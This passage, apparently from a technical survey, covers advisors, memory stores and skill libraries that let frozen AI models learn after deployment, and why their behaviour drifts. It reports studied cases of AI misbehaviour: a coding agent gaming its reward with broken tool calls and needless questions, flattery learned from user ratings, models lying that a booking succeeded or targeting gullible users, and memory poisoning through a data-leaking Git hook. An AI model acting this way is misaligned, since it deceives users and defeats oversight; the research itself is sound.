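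These tests are small, with 25 tax cases, 50 sentences and 49 problems from a single Python library. GPT-5.2's improvement on tax is about five more correct cases. An advisor also adds little when the larger model already has the information the advisor would supply. The translation advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but GPT-5's by only 1.6, and an advisor for mathematics problems did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results.

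Operators who can train the larger model directly should expect better results from doing so. On the translation task, direct training raised an open model's score from 31.2 to 42.4, while an advisor raised it to 39.0, about 70% of that gain.

Advisors did best at learning personal preferences. In one experiment, five named users each wanted reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words. The advisor saw only the name and the task, and learned from a score that rose as the review approached the right length. The score reached 0.94 out of 1. With 100 users, the advisor raised the average score from 0.62 to 0.85, whereas a prompt that listed everyone's preference reached only 0.63.

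### Finding the advice that mattered

An agent may take dozens of steps and receive several pieces of advice before it gets a single score. GRPO then gives all the advice the same credit, even if only one piece made a difference.

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, train an advisor called Caddie by pausing an agent at a random step. Caddie writes 16 pieces of advice for that situation, and the frozen agent continues from it once with each piece. Because everything before the pause is the same, any difference in success comes from the advice or from chance. On questions that require combining several documents, Caddie raised the success rate from 21.6% to 46.9% for the model it had trained with. It also improved three other models by 9 to 13 percentage points when the documents were supplied, but by only 1 to 6 points when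 the models had to search Wikipedia.

On mathematics problems, the advisor increasingly wrote whole solutions for the larger model to copy. The objective allows this, since a correct solution that the larger model always copies earns the maximum reward. This is bad for oversight because the small model solves the problems while the operator relies on tests of the large one. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains advisors on high-level criticism only, and reports that they raised six coding agents' solve rates by 5.6% to 16.0%.

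AdviSD, a method that Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of the same name, uses the record of a completed task to work out which advice to correct. Suppose an agent searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. After a failed booking, a reviewer might suggest better advice for both steps. Only the second suggestion would help, and training on the first could change the advisor's behaviour elsewhere. AdviSD therefore filters the suggestions:

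1. Before each of the agent's responses, the advisor either writes advice or abstains.
2. After an imperfect attempt, another model reads the record and the results of automatic checks. It flags up to five decisions where different advice, or none, would have been better.
3. For each flagged piece of advice, the advisor calculates how probable the agent's recorded response was with the advice in the prompt and without it. AdviSD keeps the correction only if the two differ by more than a threshold.
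4. A copy of the advisor that sees the feedback acts as a teacher. Training moves the advisor, which sees only the original situation, towards the teacher's word probabilities.

The quantity in the third step is

c = average over the response's tokens of [ log p(token | with advice) − log p(token | without advice) ]

The threshold is set so that 95% of irrelevant advice, taken from other tasks, falls below it. Because c is always zero for an abstention, AdviSD keeps all flagged abstentions. Ordinary GRPO training continues on every attempt alongside these corrections.

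On BFCL-v3, a benchmark of conversations in which an agent must use software tools, the percentages of tasks completed were:

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Untrained | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Trained on rewards only | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Rewards and all corrections | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| Rewards and a random selection of corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

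Most of the gain over reward-only training came from choosing which corrections to learn, since learning from all of them or from a similar number chosen at random helped much less. This is somewhat surprising, because c measures how the advice changes the advisor's own prediction rather than the agent's behaviour. When Agrawal and colleagues swapped advisors between Gemini and Claude, AdviSD still beat reward-only training by 3.1 points in both directions, but the swapped advisors did less well than advisors trained for the model they were advising.

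In one training run with Claude, the advisor abstained on 23.8% of decisions in the first 20 updates and 43.5% in the second half of training. When the advisor abstains more often, the operator has fewer prompts to check and there are fewer chances for bad advice to do harm.

### What live feedback would change

Most of these advisors learned from task rewards based on automatic checks, similarity to a reference answer, or simulated preferences, some of which an AI judge scored. The advisors in *Steer, Don't Solve* learned instead from a stronger model's criticism and an AI judge's preferences. None of the advisors in either group learned from customers, and several parts of the training would work differently if they did.

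GRPO needs several answers to the same request, but a customer sees only one reply. Caddie also has to return to the same point repeatedly, which a shop can't do in a live conversation. AdviSD's filter works on recorded responses, but its GRPO stage still uses eight attempts at each task. A shop learning from live traffic would have only logged bandit feedback, which covers only the reply it sent to each request.

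One part of that problem is easier with an advisor. An off-policy estimate for a new advisor needs the ratio of the probabilities of each recorded advice and reply under the new and old systems. The frozen model's probability appears in both and cancels out:

[ A_new(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z) ] / [ A_old(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z) ] = A_new(z | x) / A_old(z | x)

The shop runs the advisor itself, so it can log these probabilities even if the larger model's provider reveals no probabilities. The cancellation fails if the provider changes the model, and long advice can still produce unstable ratios.

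Delay would also matter, because if the shop retrains weekly but waits two weeks to see whether a ticket reopens, each outcome reflects advice from an earlier version of the advisor, and perhaps an older returns policy. Larger models don't reliably ignore outdated guidance. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with out-of-date experience in their context completed 46% of tasks, and telling them that the service had changed raised this only to 50%.

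Customer ratings are much noisier than automatic checks. If one style of advice satisfies 70% of customers and another 75%, the shop needs about 640 conversations with each before the gap is twice its standard error. If a random 20% of ratings are the opposite of what the customer thought, the measured gap shrinks to three percentage points and the shop needs more than 2,000 conversations with each.

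The most serious problem is advice that pleases customers without helping them. The review-length experiment showed that an advisor can discover a hidden preference from a score alone, so it could also discover that customers like flattery or false reassurance. The advice "Promise the refund by Friday" may earn good ratings before Friday even if the shop can't keep the promise. Safety training might stop the larger model from telling an obvious lie, but probably not from following advice such as "Don't mention the return fee unless asked". Rewarding verified outcomes as well as ratings would help, but it would not catch harms that nobody records.

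### Does readable advice make oversight easier?

The shop's staff could at least read that instruction about the return fee in the log, whereas they couldn't read a habit in an adapter's weights. In one of Asawa and colleagues' examples, a user called Matei wanted ten-word reviews. A reviewer could see that the advisor suggested 500 to 600 words before training and 8 to 10 afterwards.

Readable advice can also help trace an error. In a customer-service test by Polezhaev and colleagues, an untrained advisor told the agent to refund a Visa card although the customer had paid by Mastercard. The agent used the Visa card, and the return failed.

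An operator can make advice still easier to check by limiting what the advisor may write. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) applies this to a financial research agent that the company Samaya uses in production. The advisor fills in a short form, partly by choosing from 103 general instructions such as "cover all named entities in the query". On a public benchmark of 220 questions, the advisor raised the share of grading criteria that the agent met from 52.9% to 56.6%, and the cost per question from $0.93 to $1.14. An operator could count how often each instruction appears and block any that cause trouble. Koyluoglu trained this advisor once, on graded questions, and leaves learning after deployment as an open problem.

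Free-text advice offers less assurance, because the reward does not require it to make sense to people. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts that worked well but tended to be gibberish. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with methods that search only for the prompt most likely to produce a given answer, and includes readability in its own search. RLPrompt's gibberish also worked on other models, which weakens Asawa and colleagues' argument that their advice must be interpretable because it helps other models. The advice printed in their paper is plain English, probably because their advisors started as ordinary language models, but further training could make it less readable.

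Even plain advice may not explain what the larger model did. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that receive short written lessons from earlier tasks. In one system, removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols made little difference. This suggests that the lessons helped for some reason other than their content.

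That study covers stored lessons, not trained advice. Training rewards an advisor for its effect on the answer, so the content of its advice is more likely to matter, but an operator should check. The shop could rerun 200 stored requests with the original advice, with no advice, and with advice written for a different request. If the mismatched advice works as well as the original, staff cannot learn why the larger model replied as it did by reading the original advice.

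## Memory stores and skill libraries

A memory store reuses lessons from earlier requests, whereas an advisor writes new guidance for each one. The frozen model can write the lessons itself, so the operator doesn't have to train a second model.

The shop's assistant could learn this way in five steps:

1. A conversation ends. The assistant has refused to refund a cracked mug because the 30-day return period had passed.
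2. Feedback arrives. A supervisor reverses the decision, since the limit does not apply to goods that arrive damaged.
3. In a reflection step, the frozen model rereads the conversation together with the feedback and writes a lesson: "When an item arrived damaged, offer a refund even after 30 days."
4. A curation program compares the lesson with the existing ones, merges duplicates and deletes lessons that no longer help.
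5. When another customer reports damaged goods, the system retrieves the lesson and puts it in the model's context.

Feedback trains the store by determining its contents, which change how the system acts. This training uses no gradients and usually has no measure of error to reduce. Unlike a small enough gradient step, which lowers the error on the data it uses, a new sentence in the store may help, do nothing or do harm. The model has to infer which of its actions caused a failure, and a lesson based on a wrong inference can read just as well as a correct one.

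### The banking experiment

Tablan and colleagues tested this kind of learning on 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. In each task, GPT-5.2 plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent can read and change the bank's database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. It starts without the bank's rules, so it has to search about 700 policy documents for them.

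The baseline agent has this document search but remembers nothing between conversations. The learning agents also have Spark, a memory store that starts empty. Each agent goes through four rounds, attempting all 97 tasks once per round. After every conversation, one learning agent receives only a verdict of right or wrong. The other receives the same verdict and, after each failure, the full sequence of actions that would have solved the task.

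| Model and feedback | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

Verdicts raised Mistral's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections to 2.6 times. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 5 with verdicts and 22 with corrections. The improvement came between rounds. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while the baseline stayed flat.

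The hold rate is the chance that an agent that solved a task in one round solves it again in the next. The baseline is the hold rate of agents without memory, which tend to succeed repeatedly on the same easy tasks. Mistral's hold rate was 65% with corrections, only slightly above its 61% without memory. With verdicts alone, Mistral found few new solutions but usually repeated them in the next round.

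Tablan and colleagues then froze the two stores built from corrections and gave each model the other's. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% with Claude's store, above the 24% it reached with its own even in the last round. Claude's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's store, so lessons from a much weaker model still helped. Unlike an adapter, a memory store may therefore stay useful after the operator changes models.

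### Rules for writing to the store

Tablan and colleagues took several precautions to keep the agent from saving bad lessons. The agent can't save anything during a conversation, when it may be confidently wrong. Once the outcome is known, it writes one main rule of the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action". The WHEN part has to describe something a later agent could observe, such as what the customer insisted on. The THEN part has to give product names, amounts and other decisive details exactly. After a correction, a program compares the rule with the correct solution and rejects the rule if any of these details are missing.

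If the agent failed and knows only the verdict, it may record what to avoid but must not guess at the right action. It must not state a fact without evidence from the conversation, save customers' names or account numbers, or weaken or contradict a rule that an outcome has verified. When two similar situations call for different actions, it may combine their rules into one with two branches, but it must keep both actions word for word.

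Spark filters out malicious or low-value lessons, merges duplicates and ranks lessons partly by how useful agents found them. Nobody reviews the lessons by hand. The experiment did not remove the precautions one at a time, so it can't show which matter.

### How far the banking results reach

The agents attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so after a correction the store held the answer to a task they would see again. The simulated customer's wording varied between rounds, so the agent still had to recognise the situation. But the lessons did not seem to help with unfamiliar tasks. Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the learning agents did about as well in that round as the agents without memory (5 and 9 tasks against 6 for Mistral, and 26 against 22 for Claude). Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its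 own rule. Such a store could therefore be more useful to a shop whose difficult cases often recur.

The feedback was also perfect and immediate. A real supervisor sometimes makes mistakes, and the ban on weakening verified rules would then keep a wrong rule in place even when later evidence contradicted it.

All three versions of Mistral solved only 3 of the 97 tasks in every round. This is partly unavoidable, because the agent usually has to fail once before it can learn from a correction. Each condition ran only once, and the study did not compare the results with a store that saved the correct action sequences unedited. The three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, but they have released the test software and data so others can check the results.

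### Skills that the agent executes

*Memento-Skills* stores procedures that the agent can run. Each skill is a folder with a written description, prompts and program code. The system starts with five basic skills, such as web search, and handles each task as follows:

1. A router picks a skill, or the system creates one if nothing suitable exists.
2. The frozen model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, carries out the skill.
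3. A judge compares the answer with the correct one, and the system updates the skill's success rate.
4. After a wrong answer, a model reads the record of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites its files. If that skill has failed too often, the system designs a new one.
5. The system invents a test for the changed skill, runs it, and restores the old version if the new one fails.
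6. The agent tries the task again, up to a fixed number of times.

On 100 training questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the success rate rose from 65.1% on the first attempt to 91.6% by the third round. This overstates how much the agent learned, because it was retrying questions after the judge had rejected its earlier answers. On 65 new questions, the system scored 66.0%, and a version that retrieved skills but never improved them scored 52.3%, a difference of about nine questions. The system never used most of the improved skills on the new questions, which had little in common with the training questions, so it is unclear where the gain came from.

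The results were more convincing on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The system answered 38.7% of 342 new questions correctly, while the version without improvement answered 17.9%. The new questions covered the same eight subjects as the training questions, and the agent often reused skills from one biology question on another. The library grew from 5 skills to 41 on GAIA and to 235 on the exam.

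A larger library makes it harder to choose the right skill. *Memento-Skills* trained its router on invented requests to pick skills that work, not just those with similar wording. The router ranked the right skill first for 60% of test requests, compared with 54% for the same text encoder without this training and 32% for keyword search. The agent then completed 80%, 79% and 50% of tasks, respectively, so the extra training made almost no difference to task completion.

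These benchmarks supply a correct answer for every question, which a live service rarely has. Stored code can also do more damage than a stored sentence. The system tests whether a changed skill works, but the paper leaves for future work whether a skill harms anything else while it runs.

### Which changes need new weights?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares updating only text with training weights. The text methods are GEPA, which rewrites a prompt, and ACE, which edits a written playbook. The weight methods include GRPO, ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and self-distillation, which trains a model while pulling it towards its own earlier behaviour. Most tests used the small model Qwen3-8B.

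| Kind of change | Text updates | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects, one after another | GEPA improved by almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of it after moving on to biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three subjects |
| Facts that change | GEPA had the best score on changed facts (0.24 out of 1), but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average, while self-distillation fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts |
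| Weak trends in company filings | GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting share prices in later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, where chance is about 50% |
| Linked tasks in an email program | ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5% | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's examples raised an 8-billion-weight model's success from 0% to 40.0% |

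Written text seems to work best for knowledge someone can state, such as a new fact or the steps of a procedure. It did badly on the company filings, where any useful pattern is faint and spread over thousands of pages. GEPA's prompt for that task filled up with generic advice about financial analysis.

Some of these differences are uncertain. In a cleaned version of the test on changing facts, which left out cosmetic edits and gave credit for partly correct answers, self-distillation no longer worsened answers about the unchanged facts. The 62% is also uncertain, because only one later year was left to predict by the end of the sequence, and its 50 test filings give a standard error of about seven percentage points.

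The text methods include the whole prompt or playbook with every question. A store that retrieved financial lessons only for financial questions might have kept those lessons when biology questions followed. The weight methods changed all of the model's weights, so their results don't show what an adapter could do.

An operator can also train both the prompts and the weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between using GEPA to improve a set of prompts for the current model and using reinforcement learning to make six updates to the weights with those prompts in place. The prompts hold what is specific to a task, so the weights need to change less. On a difficult fact-checking task, the trained weights and prompts together scored 21.2%, compared with 11.6% for the trained weights with the original prompt and 10.6% for the original weights with the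 new prompts. On mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the weights.

The combined method helped most when the task changed during training. After 200 updates on fact-checking, training switched to predicting the output of computer programs. Over the next 200 updates, weight training alone gained 2.6 percentage points on the new task, and the combined method gained 21.3. However, the combined method changes the base model's weights instead of keeping them frozen.

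### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

A memory store can get worse even if every experience that goes into it is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it solved every time without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds of revision, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

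Stronger models delayed the decline but did not avoid it. In a longer test, a coding agent had full freedom to inspect, revise and delete its own notes over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

At the end, Claude still benefited from its notes, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek would have done better without notes. An operator who tested such a store at its peak would have approved it and missed the later decline.

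Zhang and colleagues found that models merged lessons from unrelated problems, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and wrote rules that fitted only the examples they had seen. In a simulated web shop, removing a single stored procedure raised the success rate, because the procedure had led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now".

Zhang and colleagues also restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. It scored 43.2% with ordinary rewriting, 50.0% when it could add lessons but not edit old ones, and 70.0% when it also couldn't see the old ones while writing. With the original records of solved problems and no lessons, it scored 76.6%. In these figures, hiding the old lessons made a bigger difference (20 points) than preventing edits (6.8 points), although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step. Models seem to repeat mistakes from earlier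 lessons in new ones.

These results support the banking experiment's ban on editing verified rules. They also suggest that an operator should keep the original conversations so it can rebuild the lessons later. But raw records take up more and more space, and a shop can't keep customers' messages forever if they contain personal data.

### Outdated lessons and wrong retrieval

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions in which facts piled up and sometimes changed. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, four of the systems performed as follows:

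| Memory system | Stored facts lost | Accuracy lost to similar entries | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| A summary that the model keeps rewriting | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Mem0, which extracts separate facts | 8% | 18 points | 35% |

Systems that keep everything tend to return outdated values, while systems that rewrite their memory keep up with changes but lose facts that never changed. The self-managed notes did well here, but with the weaker GPT-4o mini they lost 76% of the facts. They also depended on the model staying the same. When Zhu and colleagues switched partway through to a different model for maintaining the memory, one of the rewriting systems lost another 64% of its facts. Stores that retrieve separate entries were almost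 unaffected. An operator that rents its base model should therefore be wary of letting the model rewrite the whole memory.

Wrong retrieval is hard to notice because the reply usually looks normal. As similar entries built up, the agents rarely said they didn't know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The shop's assistant might quote the return period for shoes to a customer who bought headphones. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) found that when the stored facts were almost identical, search by similarity of meaning put the right one first only 20% of the time. Lookup by an exact key, such as a product and the type of rule, was right every time. Zahn and Chana are promoting this kind of store, which works only when a program can turn the customer's question into a key.

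An agent may retrieve the right lesson and still not act on it. In one test in *When Does Memory Help* (2026), the correct value was in the retrieved text in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 situations in which new information makes an old memory invalid, tests separately whether models notice the change and whether they act on it. Models that recognised an outdated memory did not always use the new information, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true. The shop should therefore delete the old returns policy from its memory store when the policy changes, rather than rely on the model to prefer the newer entry. These studies measured whether agents remembered correctly, not whether accumulated memories make them less safe.

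### Rules lost in compaction

Agents on long tasks also lose information from their working context. In a process called compaction, when the context nears the model's limit, the software has the model summarize it and continues from the summary alone. Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 facts into a summary about 37 times shorter, and 60% of the facts were lost. When asked about a missing fact, the model reported that it was missing. Of 20 project rules, such as a ban on a particular database, 91% survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three, but the model kept working without the lost rules and gave no warning that they were missing.

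Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same problem in long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, although the models had explicit instructions to include constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Losing the rules did not explain the cheating, which began before the first summary.

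In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the users' requirements for the product, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a product requirement by looking at its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation. Task scores barely reflect the loss because the finished product can still pass its tests. For the two models with the largest context limits, starting compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference to their scores.

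*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that at most 28.6% of such side instructions survived in a set of natural coding cases. In its example, a user asks to approve deletions first, but the summary omits this and the agent deletes ten emails without asking. The paper's remedy is to extract the user's constraints and keep them separate from the summary. The shop could do the same with a rule such as "Ask a supervisor before refunding more than €100". The software would add the rule back to the context after every compaction. The refund software should also enforce the limit.

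## How behaviour drifts although the base model does not change

Freezing the weights θ rules out only one source of drift. The update rule φₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, Dₜ) can still move the component somewhere nobody intended, for four main reasons:

| Cause | Where it enters the loop | What it could look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback rewards something other than what the operator wants | The rewards r in the log Dₜ | A filter loses points for complaints but earns none for good replies, so it holds everything |
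| The component shapes the data it learns from next | The dependence of Dₜ on φₜ | Well-rated refunds fill the memory store, which leads to more refunds |
| The system reuses past successes without the conditions that made them safe | The retrieval of old items in new situations | A lesson about changing delivery addresses leaves out the identity check |
| Small changes accumulate | The repetition of U | Of fifty new tools, each probably harmless, one leaks data |

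### Escaping a penalty

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits a programmer's code. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all of the model's weights and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, this raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Because of two well-documented errors in the rewards, Composer also learned two ways of avoiding penalties.

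Cursor's model Composer has to call tools, for example to open a file, and Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a task 20% of the time. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing. Training makes the penalised attempts less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to one, broken calls become more likely even though they earn no reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

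The other problem was that Composer asked needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user to clarify the request instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking worse than editing. Composer would have edited less and less, but Cursor's staff noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward.

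The lesson about reward design also applies to add-ons around a frozen base model, although Composer has no frozen base. Training an advisor or an adapter also uses a reward, and a loophole in that reward shifts φ just as it shifted Composer's weights. An advisor could learn to write "Ask a clarifying question first" above every difficult request. Even a filter that can only pass or hold drafts can avoid all complaints by holding every draft.

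Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but the argument fails when users like the bad behaviour.

### When users approve of the wrong reply

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the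 main reward, which had limited flattery.

Offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial, like the new reward, relied largely on whether people approved of the replies, so it was poorly suited to detecting a problem caused by rewarding approval.

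Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown the danger in a simulation the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the ratings of simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user would rate this highly.

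When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from what they had told it about themselves. It targeted them and behaved properly with most others. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two of these users, with a 13% chance of finding none. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

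Williams and colleagues chose the share of gullible users and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the users' backgrounds, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. Evidence from real conversations is milder but consistent with the experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. However, among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a component on these ratings could therefore favour the riskier replies, although the study can't show whether users liked the distortion or something else about the conversation.

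A memory store may increase flattery even if nobody trains on ratings. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users. User profiles like those a memory system keeps produced the largest increases in excessive agreement. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems may make models more sycophantic across sessions. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

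### Learning from its own choices

A small difference in ratings can have a large effect when each version of a component produces the data for the next. Suppose the shop's memory store keeps only well-rated conversations, and the assistant offers refunds as often as they appear there. Customers rate refunds well 90% of the time and explanations 60% of the time. In the first week, 10% of replies are refunds. Their share of the well-rated conversations is

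(0.9 × 0.10) / (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.90) ≈ 14%

so 14% of the next week's replies are refunds. Each update multiplies the odds of a refund by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The share reaches 46% after five updates and 86% after ten, although customers' opinions haven't changed. If the shop had learned only once, from the first week's log, the share would have stopped at 14%.

Real agents don't copy proportions this exactly, and their behaviour can change much more suddenly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a frozen model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, that stored its past actions and their ratings. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which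 it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

Shao and colleagues use the term "deployment-time reward hacking" for cases where an agent follows a shortcut that earned good ratings in the past, even when it harms the customer or the business. One agent offered refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. Another, whose memory linked reassurance with success, told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing.

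A further experiment used memories written by hand to test more models under controlled conditions. Its 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and each contained three successful experiences, three failures and a new query. On average, the seven models behaved unsafely 72% of the time with the memories and never without them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the experiment with 11 newer models. This is a replication but not an independent one, since the two teams share several members. Averaged over the models, the share of unsafe responses was:

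| Domain | No memories | With memories | With memories and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Results varied widely between models around these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any domain, while GPT-5.2 responded unsafely in every customer-service case but never in finance. The choice of base model therefore matters a lot, even though its weights don't change. The sales result is also less dramatic than it looks, because many models already behaved unsafely in sales without memories.

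### Successes without their safety context

The memories in those experiments recorded a bad habit that had earned good ratings, but memories of good work can cause harm too. Suppose the shop's assistant has changed delivery addresses for 20 customers who had all already proved their identity. It stores the lesson "When a customer asks for a new address, update it at once." The lesson was right in all 20 conversations, but it leaves out the identity check, so a thief could use it to redirect a parcel. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of this research, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) emphasise that initially harmless information can become unsafe when a system applies it more widely, or gives it more authority, than the original situation justified.

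Shao and colleagues measured this effect in a coding agent based on the frozen model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems in three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code:

| | Before it had memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |

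Refusals therefore fell by 45 percentage points, and successful attacks rose from one to 33. The remaining 40 or so responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks. Some of the change may come from the wording of the prompt rather than from the memories. The prompt that supplied the memories also told the agent to use them to complete the current task, an instruction the earlier prompt did not include.

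Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ruled out another explanation, that any longer prompt makes a model less careful. Their agents gathered memories only from harmless web tasks and then faced harmful ones. In a control condition, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The share of harmful tasks that succeeded was:

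| Frozen model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the increase. Retrieving more memories at once also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

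Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a safe response had become unsafe and found that the memories mostly described how to carry out a task, rather than when to refuse one. But in a simulated household, between 18% and 39% of these reversals, depending on the model, occurred because the memories had corrected output formatting that previously stopped the agent from finishing the task. Part of the rise in harm in that setting therefore came from the agent becoming more capable rather than less cautious.

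Selecting among finished answers can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise the steps a frozen model follows when it writes code, using only ordinary programming problems. The resulting procedure generated three answers and chose one. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. In one case, the selection step chose an answer that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. A critic that the shop trained to prefer complete replies could make the same kind of mistake.

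An attacker can also set up the successful task that the agent learns from. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically as people work on a project. The hook sends local settings files to a "team" address, and the agent saves it as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone in another session asks only for the project's standard hooks, and the agent installs one that sends the settings to an outside address.

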